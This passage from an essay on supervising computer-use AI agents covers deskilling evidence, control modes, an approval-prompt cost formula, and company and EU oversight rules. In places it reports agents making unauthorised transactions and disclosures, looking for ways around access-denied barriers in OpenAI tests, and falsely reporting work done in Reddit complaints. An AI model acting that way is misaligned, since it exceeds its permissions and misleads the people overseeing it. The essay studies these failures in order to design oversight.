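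The pilots had more trouble with thinking tasks. When they navigated without the flight computer, which none of them had practised recently, seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which a pilot who can't land must break off the approach. Six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. Fifteen tuned the older equipment correctly, so they still knew how to work it, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next.

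Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that would have warned the pilots. All 16 pilots remarked on a faulty altimeter, but only 11 visibly compared it with another one, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. A bookkeeper who is out of practice might similarly sense that an invoice is odd without working out what to compare it with.

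Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may preserve their navigation skill by following the flight while the automation works. This is plausible, but daydreaming could also cause navigation errors directly, without any loss of skill.

The researchers tested each pilot once, with no comparison group that had flown without automation, so they couldn't measure how much skill anyone had lost. Still, all 16 pilots reported considerable early training in the older kind of navigation. Casner and colleagues also cite a 1971 experiment in which pilots stopped flying for four months. Their handling of the aircraft lasted much better than their memory for procedures and ability to recognise abnormal situations. The two studies make it likely that thinking skills decay, but how much is uncertain.

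### The colonoscopy dispute

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) includes the earlier measurement that the pilot study lacks. It followed 19 experienced Polish doctors at four clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during a bowel examination, and they used it only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those in the three months after.

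Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

However, the clinics' total number of examinations also rose in those months, from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended a screening programme and the clinics took more patients from the waiting list. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the extra work might have lowered detection. He also questions whether doctors with about 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. They may have changed their habits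 instead.

The two clinics with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could also have happened because luck had raised those clinics' earlier rates. The effect remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no measure of how long the doctors spent on each examination, so they couldn't check whether the doctors were hurrying.

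The most puzzling figure is the detection rate with AI, which was only 25.3% in the later period. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because exposure to it has already made the doctors in the comparison group worse. A simpler explanation could also fit the figure: the patients or the workload changed in a way that lowered detection with and without AI.

A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, found no decline. It followed one Japanese hospital from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half of its examination rooms, and analysed 4,712 patients, matched so that the groups with and without AI were similar. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved further, and the others showed no significant change.

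That study was also observational, and it covered a single hospital, which may have unusual training or staff. But the hospital used both kinds of room throughout, so a sudden change in workload is less likely to explain its results. In both countries, about half the patients examined after the AI arrived were examined without it, so regular unaided work can't by itself explain why only the Polish rate fell. The Polish result is a good reason to run the randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues call for, but it doesn't establish that experienced doctors lose their skill.

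### Learning with AI at hand

The evidence that people fail to acquire skills is stronger, because researchers have randomly assigned people to work with or without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study for Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a programming library that none of them had used. Half could consult a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. All participants had up to 35 minutes, then took a quiz without AI.

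The programmers with AI weren't significantly faster, and they scored about four points lower on the 27-point quiz (d = 0.74), a gap that Shen and Tamkin report as 17%. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which required them to find what was wrong with a piece of code. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. A trainee bookkeeper may likewise learn a lot from working out why an account doesn't balance.

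Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The four programmers who delegated all the work finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two had the assistant write the code, then asked questions until they understood it, and they scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the keener learners may have chosen the approaches that scored higher. The quiz also came straight after the task, so the experiment can't show whether the AI group would have caught up with more experience.

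Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than chat assistants do, because users of agents don't have to think as hard about what to ask. Their experiment didn't test this.

Similar effects appear in school-level mathematics. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 adults. In the second, some participants had a chatbot for 11 fraction problems, then it was removed without warning for the last three. They solved 71% of those three, compared with 77% for people who had never had it (d = −0.20). Those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who said they had asked for hints solved 76%.

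Adults are unlikely to forget fractions in 15 minutes, so the drop probably reflects missed practice, less patience or both, particularly since participants' pay didn't depend on their answers. Liu and colleagues also caution that people chose whether to ask for answers or hints, so that comparison doesn't prove that the choice caused the difference.

Other experiments found smaller effects or none. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people solved logic puzzles with cheap, expensive or no help from a simulated AI. Afterwards, without help, all three groups were equally accurate, although the cheap-help group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had never had help. People who had spent more of their time working alone before asking for help improved more. Once Wu and colleagues controlled for this, the number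 of requests made little difference.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a similarly mixed record. In one study, unrestricted AI help lowered high-school students' mathematics scores when they later worked without it, but a tutor designed to guide them largely avoided this harm. In another, Karny and colleagues found that AI improved performance while it was available and caused no detectable harm afterwards.

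These experiments suggest that people tend to learn less when AI replaces their own attempt at a problem. They last minutes or hours, so they provide little evidence about effects over years of work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) argues that existing measurements can't determine whether AI is eroding skill formation across the population, because usage records don't show what people could do without AI.

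### Knowing one particular system

A person can also finish work with an agent without knowing what is in it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computing students build a small web game. Some used an agent that proposed edits to their code for them to accept or reject. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

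The students with the agent worked faster and more accurately, but scored much lower overall on questions about their own code (d > 0.80), such as which functions it contained and what a particular piece was for. The exception was questions about what would happen if the code changed. Students who accepted edits automatically tended to understand less.

All the students then had to add features with only the chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, because they started from better code. Once Balepur and colleagues accounted for that difference in code, the students who had used the agent did worse.

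Among the students who used the agent, novices submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well. A manager who saw only the finished work couldn't have told the two groups apart. The same could happen in an accounts department, where a trainee may produce a ledger that looks perfect but be unable to explain why an invoice is in a particular month.

*(Im)Paired Programming* used GPT-4.1, an old model by late 2026. A better agent would presumably write better code, but that alone wouldn't make its users understand the code.

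Accounts of desktop work are mostly anecdotal. *From Struggle to Success* (2026), a study of computer guidance for screen reader users, describes a participant who had a coding agent do an Excel task without opening Excel himself. The agent accidentally emptied the file, and he could continue only after duplicating the file by hand, an ordinary computer skill that an agent would normally make unnecessary.

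### Which skills matter in computer work

If the bookkeeper forgets where a button is on the bank's site, she can find it again in a minute or two, and the bank will probably redesign the site anyway. Losing the ability to tell a wrong invoice from a right one is more serious, because every mode of control relies on her to make that check. In suggestion-only mode she would copy the wrong amount, in confirm-before-act mode she would approve it, and under full autonomy she would read the report and see nothing odd.

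Suppose an agent handles 2,000 invoices a year and gets 20 wrong. If the person reviewing its work catches 12 of the errors, eight get through. If her judgement declines and she catches only six, 14 get through, although the agent is no worse than before. The firm may not notice the change, because the errors she misses aren't recorded as errors.

The two kinds of skill are easy to separate in an expert but not in a trainee. Typing 500 invoices teaches a trainee roughly what Alder Print charges, which suppliers send corrections and what a normal account number looks like. Bainbridge held that such knowledge develops only through use and feedback. If an employer removes the typing, trainees may therefore not gain this knowledge unless they get it some other way.

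Even without an agent, the bookkeeper could be out of practice at recovering from errors, because she may need to recall a transfer or restore a deleted file only once a year. A written procedure would help, though Bainbridge warned that procedures can't cover every possibility and that someone still has to handle what they leave out.

### What to expect from each mode

The table applies these findings to an expert, who already has the skill, and a novice, who is still learning it.

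| Mode | Expert | Novice | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion-only | Keeps the procedure; judgement may fade if she copies the advice | Practises the steps, but may not learn to judge the result | Conflicting colonoscopy studies for experts; Shen and Tamkin, and Liu and colleagues, for learners |
| Confirm-before-act | Procedure fades; judgement lasts if she keeps checking the evidence | Sees finished work without learning how to produce or test it | Balepur and colleagues' coding agent |
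| Full autonomy | Current knowledge goes first, then thinking skills; simple operating skills last longer | Learns little about the task | Casner and colleagues for experts; no direct test for novices |

All six predictions are extrapolations when applied to computer-use agents, because nobody appears to have measured people's unaided skill after weeks or months of work with a browser or desktop agent. The prediction for novices in confirm-before-act mode has the closest support. Students in Balepur and colleagues' study could accept or reject an agent's edits, but they were writing software and spent less than an hour on the main task.

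The prediction for experts in suggestion-only mode is the least certain because the two studies of the colonoscopy AI had conflicting results. That AI worked in this mode, marking growths while the doctor did the examination. If skill can decline even there, suggestion-only mode protects experts less than it seems to.

A person's habits may affect skill loss as much as the mode does. The programmers who delegated everything to a chat assistant learned little, even though they were nominally in suggestion-only mode. A bookkeeper whose agent works under full autonomy could stay in practice by redoing a few of its invoices every week.

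Novices probably face the larger risk. An expert has years of practice, and her skill may fade slowly, but a novice can fail to learn the skill at all if the agent does the work from the start. An employer might not notice that junior bookkeepers can't catch the agent's errors until the senior bookkeeper who does catch them retires.

Researchers could test skill loss directly by randomly assigning trainee bookkeepers to the three modes for several months, then taking the agents away and giving everyone the same invoices, some with errors.

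### Supervising agents and losing the ability to supervise

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply an argument like Bainbridge's to AI agents, maintaining that "oversight degrades the overseer". Good supervision requires critical thinking, sustained attention and knowledge of the work. They argue that extended use of AI weakens these abilities, so the people responsible for catching an agent's errors become less able to do so.

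Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well, and train later versions accordingly. A tired supervisor approves plans that are fluent and easy to skim, so training would favour such plans and make careless approval easier, even if no developer intended this. They present the loop as a risk and don't show that it has happened.

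The main claim combines the effect of supervising with the effect of no longer doing the work, and the evidence for the second effect is better. In the study of pilots, those who kept their minds on the flight made fewer errors, so attentive supervision may help preserve a skill. If lack of practice causes most of the loss, a bookkeeper could supervise an agent every morning and stay competent by doing some of the work herself every afternoon.

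Mitchell and colleagues dispute the claim that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts over many steps and asks the user to authorise its actions. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. The comparison with search engines suggests that adapting to agents will be harder, but it can't show that people will fail to adapt.

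Their remedies include regular work without AI, rotation between assisted and unassisted versions of a task, enforced breaks, and shifts that divide long periods of supervision among several people. They also want employers to stop rewarding reviewers for how much they approve. In 1983, Bainbridge had similarly proposed a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical.

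For the bookkeeper, practice might mean processing one invoice in ten by hand. If the agent saves her five minutes on each of 400 invoices a month, it saves about 33 hours, and the practice would reduce that saving by a little over three hours. She would also get an independent estimate of the agent's error rate if she worked out her own answer before looking at the agent's.

But a random tenth of her invoices would be mostly routine, and she needs practice with the unusual ones. Casner and colleagues found that pilots who reported practising with puzzling instrument readings handled instrument failures no better than the others, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar faults. Varied past cases, including forged emails and duplicate invoices, might teach her more than another 40 ordinary payments.

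Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work. If the supervisor misses one, her employer could give her a break, a different task or more training. Bainbridge had warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures, because the operator would then stop trusting it. Telling the supervisor immediately that an error was planted might reduce this problem. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge reviewers' performance.

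These remedies are still mostly proposals for agents, and they reduce the time savings that made the agent attractive. An employer therefore has to decide which skills are worth the time it takes to maintain them.

Some skill loss may not be harmful. In a letter about the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish harmful loss from "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and can give more attention to the rest. They compare this to the effects of calculators and autopilots. They consider reallocation unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the skills people need if the automation is missing, faulty or misleading.

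Van de Sande and colleagues recommend having people work for periods with the AI switched off, and measuring performance separately with and without it. They therefore agree with Mitchell and colleagues on much of the remedy, although one group sees a manageable redesign of work and the other sees a serious threat to oversight.

The firm can safely let the bookkeeper lose a skill if nobody needs it to catch the agent's errors or to keep working when the agent stops, or if something independent of the agent can do the same job. Software that compares account numbers with the bank's saved list can catch mistyped digits in her place. But if only she would know that the firm never ordered $1,840 worth of printing, the firm has to keep her in practice or train someone else to notice.

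## Which tasks suit which mode

If only the bookkeeper would know that the firm never ordered $1,840 worth of printing, the agent should ask her before it pays. It doesn't need to ask before it opens her mailbox. The best mode can change from one action to the next, and it depends mainly on six properties:

- **Size of harm:** what a mistake would cost in money, time, privacy or goodwill.
- **Reversibility:** how much of that harm someone could repair, and at what price.
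- **Ease of checking:** whether the person can tell a right action from a wrong one using the evidence she has.
- **Error rate:** how often the agent gets this kind of action wrong.
- **Number of prompts:** how many other requests she has to answer.
- **Need for the skill:** whether someone at the firm must still be able to do or judge the work without the agent.

The first five can be weighed in one calculation that compares the harm an approval prompt prevents with the burden of asking. Skill has to be considered separately, because work that wastes the bookkeeper's time today may still keep her in practice for next year.

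### What makes an action reversible

*Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical interfaces, sorts actions into three classes. A reversible action, such as ticking a box on an unsubmitted form, leaves no effect once undone. A compensatable action, such as sending a mistaken notification, has lasting effects that a second action, such as sending a cancellation, can offset. An irreversible action, such as deleting an account's archives or completing a financial settlement, can be neither undone nor offset.

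Researchers who use such classes disagree about sent emails. *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats a sent email as compensatable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) treats it as irreversible, because the agent's software can't restore the previous state by itself. Each view fits some emails. A correction repairs nearly all the damage if the agent sends Alder Print the wrong order number, but almost none if it sends them the staff's salaries.

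Reversibility also depends on who is trying to undo the action. In "Skills as Verifiable Artifacts", a program can discard a change to a file that it still holds in memory, but it can't restore a file it has deleted from a server that someone else controls. "Can You Undo It?" (2026) sorts actions into five classes, R0 to R4, according to what the person or program taking the action could restore or compensate for. Its software asks for approval for classes R2 to R4 by default. The same deletion might belong in one class for an administrator with backups and in another for a bookkeeper without them. The paper assesses severity and authorisation separately from reversibility, since an action can be irreversible but trivial, or reversible but forbidden.

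Undoing an action often requires preparation before the action is taken. *CoAgent* (2026), a system for coordinating several agents, saves the information needed to reverse a change just before making it, because the change may destroy that information. It cannot reverse external emails or payments this way.

A series of small edits can be hard to undo even if each edit is easy to reverse. Suppose the agent corrects 300 supplier names in a shared spreadsheet while the bookkeeper adds new invoices to it. If she later notices that the agent merged two suppliers with similar names, restoring the morning's copy would erase her invoices too. To undo only the agent's edits, she would need a record of each original name, which the agent's software would have had to save before changing it.

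### When an approval prompt pays

An approval prompt is worthwhile if the harm it prevents is greater than the cost of asking:

**p × c × H > a**

Here *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *c* is the catch rate, *H* is the severity of the harm after any repair, and *a* is the burden of asking. A reversible action has a small *H*, and one that is easy to check has a large *c*.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that one payment in 1,000 is harmful, that a harmful payment costs the firm $2,000, and that answering a prompt takes about 12 seconds of the bookkeeper's time, which costs $0.10 at $30 an hour. Without any check, the firm loses an average of $2 per payment. The table shows how much of that loss different checks would prevent at the catch rates from Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers.

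| Check | Catch rate | Harm prevented per payment |
|---|---|---|
| Person, early in a session | 17% | $0.34 |
| Person, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $0.10 |
| Automated reviewer | 89% | $1.78 |
| Person, in addition to the reviewer | 0.6% more | $0.01 more |

Early in a session, the prompt costs $0.10 and prevents $0.34 of harm. After 50 prompts, it only breaks even. At a 17% catch rate, asking is worthwhile when the possible loss is above about $590. At a 5% catch rate, that threshold rises to $2,000. If one payment in 100 were harmful, the thresholds would be about $59 and $200.

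Each prompt may also make later ones less effective. If the catch rate falls steadily from 17% to 5% over 50 prompts, each prompt lowers it by 0.24 percentage points, which costs about half a cent per later payment. With 20 payments still to come, the loss is about ten cents, so the prompt's full cost is about twice the value of the time spent answering it. This estimate is rough because the study couldn't show that earlier prompts caused the decline.

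People also refuse some harmless requests. In Hossain and colleagues' study of approval prompts, participants refused 8% to 14% of them, depending on the prompt's design. If each needless refusal wastes a minute of the bookkeeper's time, these refusals add four to seven cents to the average cost of asking.

A slower prompt can still be the better choice. In the same study, the most informative prompt took 17 seconds longer to answer than the short description and raised the catch rate from 45% to about 76%. The extra time costs 14 cents at the bookkeeper's wage, and the extra catches prevent 62 cents of harm. People would probably catch less in an office, but even a quarter of that benefit would slightly exceed the cost.

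At the catch rates for visibly dangerous commands, the automated reviewer prevents $1.78 of harm per payment and costs little to run, and adding a person to check every action prevents only about a cent more. But the reviewer isn't given the invoice, so it might catch almost no misread totals. Prompting the bookkeeper would then be as useful as it would be without the reviewer. It makes sense to use the reviewer for dangers visible in the action itself and to save prompts for facts that only the person knows or can look up.

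A similar calculation applies to suggestion-only mode, in which the bookkeeper pays the invoice by hand. If that takes three minutes, it costs her $1.40 more than answering a prompt. With an average loss of $2 per payment, the extra work is worthwhile only if it raises her catch rate by 70 percentage points, and the experiments on advice give no reason to expect that. If the possible loss were $200,000, the average loss would be $200 per payment, and an improvement of one percentage point would be enough.

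### Early checks and late checks

The formula treats each prompt as a separate decision, following the computer scientist Eric Horvitz's models of when software should act for a person. But an early mistake in a long task can spoil everything after it. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models how to place several checks in one task.

In an initial observational study, eight people used three commercial agents. When a result was wrong, they usually went back to the start, looked for the first error, told the agent how to fix it and waited for the agent to redo the rest. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one said "I'd rather do it myself" about checking every step.

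The model estimates how long each of these activities takes and how likely the agent is to make an error at each step. It then works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints that give the shortest expected total time. In an experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with the model's checkpoints and 265 when people checked only at the end. The checkpoints cut task time by about 29% when the error came early but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the model's checkpoints.

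Every task in that comparison contained an error, which favours frequent checks. The model was also based on the assumption that the agent got between 87.5% and 93% of its steps right. If an agent got 99.9% right, only about 1.6% of 16-step tasks would contain an error, and most extra checks would waste time. The model was further based on the assumption that people always recognise an error when they check, but in the first part of the study, they failed to identify the error in one in five of 40 tasks.

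The experiment is still useful for deciding what to ask about. If the bookkeeper's agent is preparing 20 payments from a folder of invoices, a question after the first payment could reveal that it is using last year's folder. A single prompt at the end could also reveal this, but the agent would then have to redo all 20.

Asking the agent itself whether to proceed is a poor substitute for asking a person. *SEAM* (2026) tested this by pausing an agent on the review page of a harmful booking and asking it whether to submit or stop. Harmful confirmations fell from 91.8% to 86.4% in one condition and from 75.9% to 64.4% in the other. They fell by 17 and 27 percentage points when the fact that made the booking harmful was in the site's own record, and therefore on the page, but hardly at all when that fact was in an email. A person answering an approval prompt has the same difficulty if the prompt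 leaves out the email.

### How often agents overstep

The formula also needs an error rate, and the best published figures come from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The models worked in realistic email, browsing, sales and project-management software. OpenAI made the tests difficult by including ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but every task had a safe solution. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the model must pause for the user's approval.

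| Unintended outcome | Sol without policy | Sol with policy | Astra without policy | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Disclosure of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy cut Sol's unintended outcomes by more than half but Astra's by only about an eighth, because Astra made fewer mistakes to begin with. Astra's drop was larger for transactions. The policy did not reduce Astra's data disclosures at all, which suggests that a general instruction to ask isn't enough to protect private information.

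These rates are too high to use directly in the formula, because everyday work contains far fewer traps. If the everyday rate for unauthorised transactions were a hundredth of Astra's 4.3%, a prompt before a payment with $2,000 at stake would prevent, on average, about 15 cents of harm at a 17% catch rate and about four cents at 5%. Based on this guess, asking would be worthwhile early in a session but not later.

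The risk also changes during a task. In another OpenAI test, the models ran into barriers such as "access denied" errors, mostly in low-stakes situations. Astra looked for a way around the barrier in 19% of runs, and Sol in 64%. So if the bank refuses the bookkeeper's payment, there is more reason to prompt the user before the agent's next action than before a routine click.

### Modes for eight kinds of task

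The assignments below apply the formula to an experienced user running a current agent alongside an automated reviewer. They are judgements, since nobody has compared all three modes across these tasks.

| Task | Usual mode | Main reason | Doubtful case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and searching | Full autonomy | Many steps, little harm from each | Medical or staff records |
| Drafting | Full autonomy | A draft has no effect until someone uses it | A document that colleagues can already see |
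| Reversible edits | Full autonomy, with a saved copy | Repair is cheap | Hundreds of edits mixed with the user's own |
| Purchases | Confirm-before-act above a spending limit | Refunds are uncertain | A cheap item the seller won't take back |
| Messages to others | Confirm-before-act | The recipient can't unread them | A standard receipt that a customer requested |
| Entering sensitive data | Confirm-before-act; the user types passwords | Nobody can reliably withdraw a disclosure | A home address for a familiar shop |
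| Deletion | Confirm-before-act if permanent | Loss may be total | A recycling bin that empties itself after 30 days |
| Legal, medical or large financial decisions | Suggestion-only | High stakes, and the answer depends on the person's aims | A routine tax form copied from finished accounts |

Reading is safer than acting, but a search can still reveal what the user is looking for, and any page the agent opens may contain planted instructions. The bookkeeper can give her agent full autonomy to search the suppliers' mailbox without giving it access to the staff files. Limiting where it can read protects her better than asking her to approve each email it opens, because she would soon approve them without looking.

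The user has to read and check the agent's draft when she decides to use it, and a fluent letter can make a wrong amount easy to miss. If the editing program shows the text to colleagues as the agent writes, the agent is in effect already sending messages, so it should work in a private copy.

The formula gives a starting point for the spending limit on purchases. With the invented figures and a 17% catch rate, asking would be worthwhile for payments above about $590. The limit should apply to the total paid to each supplier over a period, so the agent can't avoid it by splitting a bill. The bookkeeper should also approve the first payment to any new account, however small, because a wrong account number on file can misdirect every later payment. The $1,840 for Alder Print is above the limit, so the agent should ask and show the bookkeeper the invoice total and both account numbers.

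Messages are different because much of the harm may fall on other people. If the firm counts only its own losses in *H*, it underestimates the harm of a rude or mistaken email to a customer. For standard receipts, the firm could approve the template once and let the agent fill in only the amount and date.

Approval to share sensitive data should specify the information, the recipient and the purpose. If the bookkeeper tells the agent "You may use my details," it could give a hotel her passport number when the hotel needs only her name. She should type passwords herself, since the harm from disclosing one can extend beyond the task at hand.

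Limiting the harm an agent's mistakes can do is often easier than catching more of them. If the agent's software moves deleted files to a recycling bin and keeps them for 30 days, the user no longer needs a prompt for each deletion, provided that someone would notice a missing file in time. A short delay before each email goes out has a similar effect. The user then needs prompts only for actions that bypass these protections, such as emptying the bin.

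Under the formula, the high stakes of a large loan or a medical treatment justify more human work. The person also has to decide what she wants, such as how much risk to accept, and an agent can't check that against a document. But people can still follow bad advice in suggestion-only mode. She should write down her own view of the main facts before she reads the agent's recommendation, and show both to a lawyer, doctor or accountant if she can't judge them herself.

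The need to build skill can override any row of the table. A trainee bookkeeper should do some searches, drafts and payments by hand even where full autonomy would be safe and faster, because otherwise she may never learn to recognise a wrong invoice.

### Company guidance and European law

OpenAI gives developers of computer-use agents three levels of confirmation. At the strictest level, the user has to take over, such as for the last step of a password change or to get past a browser's security warning. At the second, the agent must ask immediately before acting. This level covers deleting data, confirming financial transactions, sending or posting anything on the user's behalf, installing new software, changing who can access something, and medical care. At the third, permission in the user's original request is enough for actions such as logging in to a site the user named, uploading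 or renaming files, and sending specific sensitive data whose use the user has approved.

This mostly agrees with the table, but OpenAI sorts actions by kind, regardless of their size. A $3 purchase needs confirmation just as a $30,000 one does. So does unsubscribing from a newsletter, although a mistake there does almost no harm. A fixed list is easier for developers to apply than an estimate of harm, and harder for an agent to justify bypassing. But it produces more prompts, which count against it in the formula.

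Under the guidance, typing sensitive data into a web form counts as sending it, so the agent has to ask before it types. This may be stricter than many users expect, but it is justified because a website can record what someone enters before anyone presses "submit".

OpenAI also tells developers to have the agent finish as much safe work as possible and ask only just before the risky action. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, however, early checks saved the most time. An early question prevents wasted work, but a late prompt can show the actual amount and payee, so the agent could ask which of two March invoices to pay as soon as it finds them, then ask for approval just before paying. OpenAI also lets the agent group several imminent actions into one request if they are well defined. Approving five payments in one prompt takes less time, but it makes a wrong one easier to overlook.

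OpenAI wants developers to enforce these rules in the software that carries out the agent's actions and to use instructions to the model only as a supplement. Astra's results support this, because it made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the difficult tests even with the confirmation policy in its instructions.

Anthropic still recommends that users of auto mode personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, although its own testers caught few dangerous commands. A developer who reviews two important changes a week is in a different position from a tester answering dozens of prompts, and a possible loss in the millions can justify a check that often fails. Anthropic also forbids its automated reviewer to approve some actions, such as sending a company's code or passwords outside the company. To take such an action, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

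Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the main European rule on human oversight, covers only "high-risk" AI systems. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires oversight to match a system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of its use. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it safely and "remain aware" of automation bias. The article doesn't prescribe approval prompts, so a developer could comply using any of the three modes if the oversight worked.

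Article 14 doesn't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The Annex III date had been 2 August 2026 (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026), but an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 extended the deadlines (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). The high-risk rules probably cover an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that pays a printer's invoice through the same browser.

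The clause on automation bias may achieve little. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that by focusing on providers, the Act doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The experiments on advice support this, since telling people to verify an aid's output didn't reliably help them. Article 14 is more concrete about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, requiring two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. A second crew member didn't help in the flight-task experiment, but those pairs worked together. Separate checks may do better if the second person can't see the first one's answer.

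### Costs the formula misses

The formula counts harmful actions, but many complaints about agents concern other failures, such as stalling or misreporting work. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 cases in which an agent had handled a delegated task in a way its user didn't expect. The largest category, at 15.4%, was agents that kept running without making progress. Another 10.3% were false reports of work done. Agents that failed to ask before a consequential action made up 4.2%, and agents that asked needlessly made up 1.2%.

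An approval prompt wouldn't help when an agent is stuck, because the user has no harmful action to refuse, but a limit on time or spending would. Approval prompts can also fail when the agent gives a false report. If it says it has compared the account numbers but hasn't, a bookkeeper may approve a payment that she would otherwise have checked.

The Reddit percentages don't show how common each problem is. Mittal and colleagues showed 73 experienced users examples of the problems and asked which they had encountered, and the answers didn't correlate with the percentages. The posts also came mostly from communities interested in coding or in running AI models.

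The users' ratings reveal a more basic problem with the formula. Users expected the kinds of failure they considered more serious to be harder to notice (ρ = −0.61, a fairly strong negative correlation). If that is right, *c* tends to be lowest where *H* is highest, and an average catch rate will overstate the value of prompts for the worst errors. These were opinions rather than measured catch rates, and only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure. Still, anyone using the formula should estimate the catch rate separately for each kind of harm, since the bookkeeper might catch most wrong totals but almost no forged account numbers.

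The effort of checking an agent's work also varies from person to person. In Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues' *Are We There Yet?* (2026), eight blind people used a desktop agent for three weeks through a tool designed for screen readers, which speak the contents of the screen or send them to a braille display. The agent, which ran on the now outdated GPT-5, fully completed 52.5% of their 1,258 commands across 12 programs. In one case it wrongly reported that Microsoft Word had no option for custom margins. A sighted user might notice the option in the menu, but a blind user might have to search through the menus one item at a time.

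A prompt that relies on a screenshot is of little use to people who use screen readers. They need the amount, the payee and any mismatch in text, in an order that makes sense when read aloud. Suggestion-only mode can also be more work for them, because it returns them to the interface they wanted help with. The value of a prompt therefore has to be estimated for the person using it, since a setting that suits most people may be wrong for that person.

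Participants wanted the agent to ask before actions that were hard to undo, and some avoided using it for banking, passwords or personal documents. They also wanted help that fell between doing a task alone and handing it over. One asked to hear their current position, the available options and what to do next. Another wanted the agent to explain how a program was organised so they could manage alone next time.
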